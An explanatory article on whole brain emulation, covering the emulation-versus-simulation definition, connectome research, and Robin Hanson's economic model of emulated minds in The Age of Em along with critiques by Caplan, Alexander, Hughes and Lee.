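# Whole Brain Emulation: Robin Hanson's Model of Emulated Minds and What It Would Take to Build Them

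## What is a whole brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan one brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that thinks and acts as that brain did. It is popularly called mind uploading, and an emulation of a particular person's brain is called an "upload". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, calls an emulated mind an "em" and has spent much of his career studying what an economy full of ems would look like. The usual technical definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

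### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branches, called dendrites, carry signals from other cells towards the cell body, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Many neurons signal by "firing", which means producing a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strengths, which is why neuroscientists think that these strengths store much of a person's memory.

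A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The first, published in 1986, covered the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. Researchers spent about fifteen years tracing its neurons in coloured pen through printed electron microscope images. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger connectome, of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses.

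Such a map leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, that alters the responses of many neurons rather than only passing a signal across one synapse. The worm has about 300 neurons, yet its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that often act as neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some of them travelled outside the synapses.

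The animals that matter here differ enormously in their number of neurons. The worm has about 300, spread through its whole body, with roughly half in the head. The fruit fly has about 140,000 in its brain (about 166,000 including the male's nerve cord), nearly 500 times as many as the worm. The mouse brain has about 70 million, about 500 times as many as the fly's. The usual figure for humans is 86 billion, about 1,200 times as many as the mouse.

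The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for emulation, since an error of less than a factor of two is small compared with the other unknowns.

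### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing how the other machine stores and processes bits. It does not reproduce the electric currents in the other machine's chips, because the software does not depend on them directly. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. They distinguish an emulation, which mimics the internal cause and effect that produces a system's outward results, from a simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

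They also give the distinction in symbols. Let a system S, for instance a brain, have a state $x(t)$ at time $t$. It receives inputs $I$, moves to its next state by a rule $f$, and produces outputs $O$ by a second rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The model, T, has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. T simulates S if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. (The accompanying inequality, $|x(t) - X(t)| < \varepsilon_1$, compares the two systems' states, not their outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues took up the wording about outputs.) T emulates S if, in addition, $F = f$ up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

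The relabelling is there because a computer's memory looks nothing like a brain, and the definition should not hold that against it. Call the relabelling $h$, so that $X = h(x)$. The condition then becomes

$$F(I, h(x)) = h(f(I, x))$$

Translating the brain's state into the model's state and then running the model for one step must give the same result as letting the brain take one step and then translating its new state.

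A traffic light, for example, has three states and a rule that takes it from green to amber to red and back to green. A program that stores 1, 2 or 3 and steps through them in a loop is an emulation of the light, since each number stands for exactly one lamp and the numbers change in the same order as the lamps. Another program could count seconds forever and choose the colour from the remainder when the count is divided by three. It would show the same colours at the same times, but its count would never return to an earlier value. Its states therefore couldn't be matched one-to-one with the three lamps, and the repeating cycle would come entirely from the output rule $G$. Sandberg and Bostrom put the condition on $F$ into their definition so that a program like this counts as a simulation rather than an emulation.

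*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* acknowledges a difficulty with its strict definition. In a chaotic system, any difference in the starting state, however small, grows until the two histories have nothing in common. A circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, and brains very plausibly are too, in which case no model will track one for long. But brains are noisy anyway, and people remain recognisably themselves. The paper therefore suggests a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, which would make its behaviour practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This standard seems reasonable, but it means that an emulation need not make the choice the person would have made in a given situation. A tester therefore has to compare ranges of behaviour, which is harder than comparing single answers.

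Whether a model counts as an emulation also depends on the level of detail used to describe the brain. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and a model can match the brain's workings at one level while ignoring those below it. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the brain it represents. They also treat fidelity (how closely a model matches the original on a stated measure) as a separate question, so a model can be an emulation but a poor one.

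### Why a diary is not enough

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it, because the copy would include any trace the event left.

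A diary could not determine its writer's brain, partly because it contains too little information. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for fifty years would leave about 18 million words, which is less than a billion bits of plain text. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human brain has at least $10^{14}$ synaptic strengths. Even at one bit per strength, the brain would hold a hundred thousand times as much information as the diary, so a vast number of different brains would be consistent with it.

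Even a log of a person's experiences and actions over a whole lifetime, which comes to less than $2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, may hold too little information to specify the brain's wiring. The brain's $10^{14}$ synapses are scattered over some $10^{22}$ possible pairings of neurons. If the wiring followed no pattern, listing which neurons are connected would take about 28 bits per synapse, or nearly $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits in all, and recording the strengths of the synapses would take more.

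Wiring follows patterns, and human brains have a great deal in common, so this sum overstates the shortfall. A language model trained on millions of other people's writing also starts with much of what people share. But it lacks whatever is unique to this writer, such as what happened to her when she was six, because other people's diaries contain no evidence of it.

### What an em requires

Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that an em requires brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. He thought none of these were good enough yet, but that all of them likely would be within roughly a century.

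The scan yields a list of cells, with each cell's type and its synapses onto other cells. A cell model is a mathematical rule for how one type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state. The computer gives each cell on the list a starting state and the rule for its type, then repeatedly calculates what each cell does next, passes the results along the synapses, and moves the clock forward. No step in this loop requires a theory of how brains reason or decide, which is why Hanson compares making an em to porting old software to a new machine.

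Hanson's first statement of the idea, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), was looser about what the parts should be. The basic unit could be a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, provided that it had limited internal states and limited ways of interacting with its neighbours. Hanson also expected failures along the way. He thought a model that got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad, and so would a good model with no connection to the world. But crude eyes and fingers might be enough for an upload to write novels or do mathematics.

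Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, interpreting and simulating. Interpreting, which Hanson's list covers only briefly, means turning the scanned images into traced cells, identified synapses and numbers that a program can use. The simulation stage includes a simulated body and possibly surroundings for it.

The 2025 report also calls for recordings of living brains at work, which neither list names as a separate requirement. Modellers need them because scanning at the scale of synapses uses dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect, but they show very little of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires. A modeller who has only the images must therefore guess a large set of numbers. With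 recordings, the modeller can adjust those numbers until the model's cells fire as the living ones did. The modeller can also set some recordings aside during the fitting and then test whether the finished model predicts them.

Building an em may not require recordings of the original person's brain activity. Hanson asks for chemical as well as spatial resolution, and a scan that showed enough of the right molecules might let a modeller infer the missing parameters from dead tissue alone. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar position for large brains. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for microscopes to follow single neurons deep inside it, so they propose that researchers learn how structure determines activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to brains that they can only scan. Researchers would use the small-animal recordings to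 build and check the cell models, and the person being uploaded would need only a brain scan. However, the plan relies on inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge.

### From *Mind Children* to *The Age of Em*

Speculation about replacing brains part by part goes back at least to the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1929. Most later writers know the version in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), in which software takes over from a conscious brain one neuron at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom call it the first popular account of a technically described route. They credit the first careful analysis to a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle, who predicted that a complete analysis of the cell connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". That was optimistic, since the largest brain with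 a finished connectome in September 2025 was still the fruit fly's.

Moravec and Merkle had written about how one might transfer a mind to a machine. In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked instead what would happen to wages and population if uploads arrived before anyone had learned to design an artificial intelligence from scratch. He argued that the most important fact about uploads is that they can be copied, fully trained, as fast as factories can build hardware for them.

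The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended. The participants set aside economics and philosophy to concentrate on feasibility, and the roadmap lists increasingly demanding success criteria, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that the technology works and is cheap, and applies standard theories, mostly from economics, to the society that would result. He told Horgan that the scenario may never happen, but that any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves a book, and he thinks this one meets that standard.

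## What does Hanson say emulated minds would do?

Raising and training a person takes about two decades, whereas a copied em could start work at once. The copy and the original would diverge only as their experiences differed. Most of Hanson's picture of em society depends on his 1994 argument that such copying would drive wages down.

### Why wages would fall

Hanson illustrated the argument with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which he treats as mostly a question of income. Let $w$ be the copy's yearly wage, $E$ the money it starts with, $r$ the interest rate, and $m$ the lowest income that she thinks would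 make the copy's life worthwhile. She agrees if

$$w + rE \ge m$$

A copy can start out in debt. If wages are high, it can borrow the price of its own computer and still have enough to live on after its loan payments. The lawyer therefore needs no savings to make copies, and each copy can make the same decision. Copying stops only when the wage has fallen to the minimum.

Some invented numbers show how far that could be. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract law however many lawyers there are, so 1,000 lawyers would earn $100,000 each and 2,000 would earn $50,000 each. Running one em costs $4,000 a year in hardware, power and cooling, and the lawyer wants another $1,000, so she won't work for less than $5,000 a year.

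| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Excess over the $5,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 20,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The copying stops at 20,000 lawyers. A human who needed at least $40,000 would have left the trade once there were more than 2,500. If another upload would accept $4,500, her copies could undercut the first lawyer's copies and take the whole market, with about 22,000 of them sharing the work. The assumption that clients spend a fixed sum is crude, but it affects only the number of lawyers. The final wage depends on the lowest wage any capable upload would accept.

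In Hanson's model, wages would fall even if most ems refused to copy themselves. In a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson says this requires enough ems willing to fill new jobs with copies, and no agreement among them to avoid competing. Training makes the second condition harder to meet, because a family of copies that had paid to train a member for a rare trade could charge well above running cost, as software firms do, and might limit its own numbers to keep the price up. Hanson answers that rivals would appear. He argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em once developers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds.

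He calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. To subsist, an em needs computers, energy, cooling and communication, and these would make up most of what the em economy produced. Ems would be poor in this sense, but they need not be hungry or ill, and they would spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings.

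Hanson's predictions of low wages and displaced human workers thus assume little more than cheap copying, competition and a few people willing to be uploaded, provided that nobody has yet built an artificial intelligence that does the same work for less. His other predictions require further assumptions about hardware, factories, law and human psychology.

### Fast minds and temporary copies

A computer could run an em faster or slower than a biological brain. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If so, an hour of an em's experience costs about the same at any speed in that range, and employers can choose the speed that suits the work. He expects a typical working em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so it would experience a year in just under nine hours.

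The speed of 1,000 times human is a compromise. Faster ems would have trouble talking to each other across a city. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the limit for natural virtual meetings, and light takes 50 microseconds to travel that far, which feels like a twentieth of a second each way at this speed. Slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended, because he expects the economy to double every month or so. A fifty-year career would last through 600 doublings at human speed, but takes 18 days at 1,000 times that speed.

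Most ems would work in virtual offices, but those doing physical work would need bodies quick enough for their minds. Small bodies move faster, so an em at this speed would have a body about a millimetre tall. The em Hanson described in 1994 would run at 260 times human speed, stand 7 millimetres tall and use 16 watts. That much power would make it glow in air, so he suggested it might live underwater to keep cool.

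Ems could also work through short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs." An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires when the day is over. In a 2016 review of the book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose operations each day are unrelated to those of the day before. The surgeon sleeps well once, and the hospital saves that rested state. It then starts a fresh copy whenever the previous one tires, so no copy needs to sleep.

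Hanson thinks spurs would do most em work and cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learned would be lost. He estimates the length of their tasks from research on fatigue, which suggests that mental performance drops by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent per minute of rest, so people need breaks for roughly a tenth of the day. He concludes that many spurs would last about an hour.

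Ems could also use spurs to settle a disagreement without revealing confidential evidence. Each of the two ems would send a spur into a sealed computer, where one spur would explain the evidence to the other. The computer would output only a single bit, for "convinced" or "not convinced", and both spurs would end.

All this requires ems who are comfortable with it. Hanson expects them to see the end of a spur as an episode they won't remember rather than as a death. Whether they would be right is a question about personal identity.

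### A thousand clans

Because employers could copy anyone, Hanson expects them to tend to copy the best workers. He calls all the copies of one original human a "clan" and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He compares the members of these clans to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Members of a clan would trust each other more than identical twins do, so each clan would borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate pay as a unit. Most working ems would have a subjective age of fifty or more, near the peak of their productivity.

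Hanson thinks a mind becomes too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries and has to retire. Retirement can be very cheap because the em can slow down. Alexander gives the example of an em with $10 in savings in a world where a year at human speed costs $100. At a thousandth of that speed, a calendar year costs ten cents, which is what the savings earn at 1 per cent interest. The em can live indefinitely, at one subjective week every twenty years, unless a war or a financial collapse destroys its hardware.

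The number of clans depends on how far the best workers outperform the next best and on how much employers value variety. Hanson conceded in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members would think alike. The book discusses a world with many more clans as a variation on its main scenario.

### Cities and growth

Ems would crowd into a few very large cities, partly for the same reasons that firms cluster today and partly because distance delays signals. Cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume. Ems who had to move physically would rarely travel between cities, since a one-hour flight would feel like six weeks.

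Reason magazine's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives the present doubling time of the world economy as about 15 years. Hanson's working figure for the em economy is one month. His reasoning begins with a standard result about growth. Economists often write output $Y$ as a function of machines $K$ and labour $L$:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $\alpha$ is often about a third. At that value, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent, so each further round of investment brings a smaller return. If factories can make workers too, then doubling both inputs doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson thinks the higher speed of ems contributes little to this growth.

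Hanson then estimates how long machines would take to reproduce themselves. Machine shops today need one to three months to produce machines equal in mass and quality to their own. A special 3D printer can print half its own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson also extrapolates from history, although he calls this a weak clue. Economic growth became more than fifty times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of that kind would make the economy double in between a week and a month.

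Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, finds these arguments "astoundingly weak". He points to zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. In *Hanson's Predictions*, where he later went through a sample of the book's claims, he took "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have raised the same objections before the last two jumps, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. Caplan (2016) answered that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles.

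Caplan's objection to Hanson's growth estimates is probably right. They cover machines that make machines, but an economy also needs mines, power stations and land, and it can't keep doubling faster than its slowest-growing essential input. Still, Caplan's own guess of a few percentage points is hard to reconcile with factories producing skilled workers, and he offers no model for it. The wage argument does not depend on either figure.

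### What happens to the humans

Ordinary humans would own many of the assets the em economy grew out of, such as land, shares and patents. Hanson expects them to live on the returns, and their wealth to grow rapidly even as their share of the world's total shrinks. Savings of $10,000 that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would be worth about $41 million after a year. Someone whose only asset was the ability to work would have no investments to grow, so Hanson has advised people since 1994 to diversify, for instance by trading a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds.

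Caplan estimates that only about 2 per cent of Hanson's book concerns biological humans. He thinks this shows that Hanson quietly assumes ems are as human as anyone else, while claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind. An author who was truly undecided about whether ems are conscious, Caplan argues, would have given humans half the book. Hanson replies that he uses words like "people" for ems because the alternatives are unreadable, and that very little happens to humans in an era that lasts a year or two of calendar time. Caplan calls the second answer bizarre, since those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He asks how many children they would have and what would happen to their politics and religion. The short era explains why humans don't change much during it, but not why their sudden wealth would leave so little to write about.

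The arrangement also lasts only while ems respect human property. Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope" and compares humans to today's pensioners, whom nobody robs en masse, partly because everyone relies on the same legal and financial system. Caplan answers with a calculation. If each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, he says, the chance in one human year is around 40 per cent. That result needs about 100 generations:

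$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

At 1,000 subjective years per calendar year and 25 years per generation, there would be only 40 generations, which lowers the risk to 18 per cent. That is still high, though Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent figure for the sake of argument. Hanson said he had only ever offered a hope. In October 2016, commenting on Caplan's (2016) account of a public debate between the two, he wrote that he had meant to give at most a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year.

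### Which minds would multiply

Hanson concluded that natural selection, which works too slowly on humans to keep up with economic change, would become a powerful force again among ems. A copy begins with exactly the values of the em it came from, whereas children inherit only some of their parents' values.

At first, falling wages would select for minds willing to work for little. In the example above, the copies that exist when the wage reaches $5,000 all come from a woman who thinks life is worth living on $5,000. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually undemanding or adaptable values, who would be most likely to repay. Hanson expected the values of the few original uploads willing to work for the least to become dominant quite soon.

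Over many rounds of copying, the lines of copies that build up the most wealth grow the most, because wealth pays for more copies. If one em's line doubles every month and another's doubles every two months, after two years the first has about 17 million members and the second has 4,096. An em who refuses to copy herself remains a single em. Copying without regard to earnings also fails, because members who can't support themselves use up the line's money. Hanson therefore expects ems to keep any leisure that improves their work enough to cover its cost and lose their taste for the rest, rather than become as poor as possible.

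Attitudes to death would change in the same way. Some ventures would probably fail, leaving the copy who attempted them bankrupt and without a computer to run on, but would pay enormously if they succeeded. Many people would refuse such ventures. Others would regard failure as much like forgetting a party because they had been too drunk, and their lines of copies would end up richer in the long run. Hanson thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to shift. Raising a child would be a poor investment when an adult copy could start work at once.

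But selection is limited to the minds that developers have scanned. Hanson says that once the most extreme of these minds dominate, further change depends on how much values can shift with age or under extreme conditions. The early em population would therefore be a very unusual sample of humanity, but still within the existing range of human minds.

### Would ems stay human?

Hanson expects early ems to have human psychology because their makers, able only to copy a brain part by part, would understand too little to redesign it. They could find a few useful adjustments, but the brain's design is so complex that removing a major human capacity would probably damage something an employer wants. Hanson expects milder changes, such as less interest in art, sex or parenting. He thinks the features most likely to last are those that support social life, serve as shared standards, or are common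 to most mammals.

Alexander doubts that this would last. Experimenting on living brains is difficult and usually illegal today, but an em laboratory could run a randomised trial on thousands of copies of one person and restore any that died. Existing drugs suppress sexual desire and sharpen concentration, and an em version could act on one small region of the brain without bodily side effects. Employers might eventually control a worker's sense of reward directly, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. He expects ems to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman" and to work in an economy that no longer serves anyone's purposes.

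In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make people more productive whether or not they feel motivated. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Hanson's example is Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job and writes long essays in his spare time. Hanson says there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of him, pretty much as he is.

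This is a good answer to the idea that employers would strip down workers' minds at once, but it is weaker on the pace of research. At 1,000 times human speed, an em laboratory runs a subjective century of experiments in about five weeks, and the era Hanson describes lasts a year or two. He limits his claim to the early part of that era and offers no assurance about what follows.

### Would employers choose docile slaves?

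Caplan reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any changes to the brain. He argues that employers who can pick a handful of people from the whole of humanity would pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also argues that neither most humans nor the law would regard ems as human, so nothing would stop their owners from enslaving them.

Caplan argues that slavery would work better on ems than it did on people. An owner who doesn't know what a slave can do will set some targets too high and then ruin good workers by punishing them for failure. With ems, he says, the owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same of every other copy. As evidence that fear can motivate complex work, he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who expected execution if they failed and built the bomb quickly.

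In response, Hanson reviewed the historical literature on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. Threats of pain worked best in simple, easily watched jobs such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. For complex work, owners more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned, and Hanson thinks a loan contract with a free worker would do as well. He adds that docility, as psychologists measure it, is associated mainly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. The review also put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's statements are wrong. The figure for the South does look far too low, since the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as slaves.

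Hanson has two further replies that don't depend on history. First, he points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scanning would destroy the original brain. Unless somebody kills people for their scans, the first ems must therefore be people who volunteered to give up their bodies, and they would be unlikely to volunteer if they expected slavery. Second, where wages are already close to the cost of hardware, an owner saves almost nothing by not paying ems.

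An owner could profit from terrorising an em even though the saved wage was trivial, if terror made the em produce, say, 20 per cent more per hour of computer time. So the disagreement between Hanson and Caplan depends on whether frightened people do better creative and technical work than willing ones. Hanson's evidence comes mostly from workers who are free to quit, as Caplan says, and Caplan's comes largely from one weapons programme.

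Much of the book depends on whether ems would be robot-like, as Caplan assumes. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 23 quotations from them and concluded that the book was about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the verdicts as misreadings or non-answers and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's premise that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure falls to 31 per cent. Hanson had set himself a modest standard, writing that he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held.

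### Could law limit copying?

Everything above assumes that governments leave copying largely unregulated. Hanson starts from lightly regulated markets because they are the simplest case to analyse, and says he is not recommending them. The sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes thought that he was, in effect. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an email exchange from 2006, Hughes proposed minimum wages, limits on working hours, and a rule reserving 30 per cent of each upload's computing time for its own use. He also favoured limits on copying and strong measures to slow the transition.

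Hanson answered that uploads could earn far more than the cost of making them only if the law prevented most of them from existing. In the lawyer example, a minimum wage of $50,000 would leave work for 2,000 uploads, and the other 18,000 would never be created. Hughes accepted that his rules would reduce the number of uploads but did not see this as a drawback, because in his view only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thinks that creating someone with a life worth living is good, so he counts the missing 18,000 against the policy, although not decisively.

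They also disagreed about enforcement. The further a law pushes wages above the cost of running an upload, the more someone gains by making illegal copies, and the more intrusive the policing must be. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, say from $1 a year to $10. In *The Age of Em* he accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but says this would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Alexander is no more hopeful, predicting in a passage Hanson quotes that humanity's power to coordinate "will not be nearly up to the task" of protecting human values from competition.

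In 1994, Hanson preferred a tax on uploads to a ban. In his example, a yearly tax of $5,000 per copy would raise the wage at which copying stops to $10,000. There would be 10,000 uploaded lawyers instead of 20,000, and the tax would raise $50 million a year to compensate the humans they had displaced. Hanson noted that, counted per head, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so when some country finally allowed uploading, the first few uploads could multiply faster and take more of the work before anyone else could compete.

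## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

In his economic analysis, Hanson assumes that engineers can build an em before anyone can explain how a mind works. He defends this assumption by comparing brains to software and by arguing that brains must keep their signals separate from most of their other physical activity.

### Porting software

Hanson described to Horgan two ways to run an old computer's program on a new machine. Programmers can watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new machine respond to the program as the old machine did. To write an emulator, they need to know what each of the old machine's basic instructions does, but nothing about the program. For example, the 6502 chip in the Apple II has 56 basic instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part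 of the program. Someone who reproduces all of them, along with the computer's memory and screen, can run an Apple II chess program without knowing how to play chess.

In Hanson's analogy, the types of brain cell are the instructions, and the arrangement of cells and synapses in one person's head is the program. Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that explanation comes in degrees, and that building an em requires understanding how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels. He had made the same point in 1994, when he wrote that a programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, but has to know the programming language.

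Chip makers publish lists of the instructions their chips follow, though, and nobody has such a list for the brain. So Hanson needs another reason to think that brain cells follow rules simple enough to write down.

### Why signals should be separable

Hanson gave that reason in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a 2011 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He starts from the idea that a brain is a signal processor, a device whose function is to maintain a particular relation between inputs and outputs. His later post *Functions /= Tautologies* gives the example of a fish, whose brain turns signals about where other fish are into directions for its muscles, so that it swims towards prey and away from predators.

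Any physical signal processor has far more degrees of freedom (independent quantities needed to describe its state) than it has signals. A wire in a computer may carry a single bit as a voltage, while its atoms vibrate in countless ways. If those vibrations could change the bit, the computer's answers might vary with temperature. Engineers prevent this by treating every voltage below one threshold as a 0 and every voltage above a higher threshold as a 1, so small disturbances don't change the bit. Hanson calls this separation of signals from other physical activity "decoupling" and argues that no signal processor can work without it, except those that deliberately use random inputs. Since evolution has put brains under strong pressure to process signals well, he expects them to be decoupled too.

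The argument is easier to assess in symbols. Let $s$ be the variables that carry signals in a cell, and let $r$ be everything else, such as the position of each water molecule. In full physical detail, the next value of $s$ depends on both of these and on the inputs $I$:

$$s(t+1) = f(I, s(t), r(t))$$

Decoupling means that there is a simpler rule, $\varphi$, which gives nearly the same result for any ordinary value of $r$:

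$$f(I, s, r) \approx \varphi(I, s)$$

A modeller who knows $\varphi$ for each type of cell can ignore $r$. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the rest of Hanson's argument from *The Age of Em* in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Hanson says that a brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, so anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain, at a proportionally larger cost. He adds that most brain signals appear to be spikes, which are especially easy to distinguish from other physical activity.

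### Artificial ears, knocks and drugs

Hanson's main evidence is the artificial ear, which about 200,000 people had in 2011. It converts sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve without simulating the ear's fluids and tissues in detail. Hanson expects that someone with one artificial and one natural ear could tell the difference, but the artificial ear serves most of the same practical purposes. He also points out that brains still work nearly as well after a knock on the side of the head. People on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, can still do most of what most jobs require.

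The drug example also supplies his standard of success. Hanson's main claim is that ems could replace human workers in most of the economy, and for that purpose "the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough. (Whether such an em would keep the original person's values is a separate question.)

This is a modest standard, especially for a spur that works for an hour and then ends, since its model has to stay accurate for only that hour. But unlike the effects of a drug, a fault in a cell model is permanent. If the fault affected how synapses change with experience, an em might do a good day's work and still be unable to learn a trade over several years. Employers would need some ems who could learn, since spurs are copies of trained workers.

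The evidence from drugs is also weaker than it looks. A moderate dose is more or less defined as one that people can function on. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can distort perception for hours, so brains are clearly not insulated from every chemical. A drugged brain also still has all of its machinery, including whatever helps it compensate for the drug, whereas a model that leaves out a class of molecules lacks everything those molecules do.

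Artificial ears support Hanson's claim that the useful function of a body part can be much simpler than its physics, but not his claim that one can copy a part of the brain without knowing its function. As the technology writer Timothy Lee pointed out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one and copying it. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a new device to do that. Artificial ears also send their signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret unfamiliar ones. In an em, the cell models themselves would have to produce any such adjustment.

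### Are brains like the weather?

Hanson's 2011 post was a reply to Lee's *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. Lee argued that an emulator's author can learn which details matter from the computer's specification, but natural systems have no specification because nobody designed them. Modellers have to judge for themselves what to leave out, and they will never get it exactly right. Lee thought the resulting small errors would grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the model's behaviour bore little relation to the brain's.

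Hanson answered that brains, unlike the weather, are signal processors. Natural selection favoured animals that reacted reliably to predators, but no similar process made the paths of storms independent of small gusts of wind.

Some of Lee's readers replied more simply that divergence might not matter. One agreed that an emulation would drift from the original, but didn't care whether it chose cornflakes or porridge three months later. Another, Joshua Grass, imagined giving a brain and its model identical inputs for a year. If they ended up in different states but both still worked, he said, the model would have failed to predict the brain but succeeded in simulating it. This fits the less strict standard Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, under which a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

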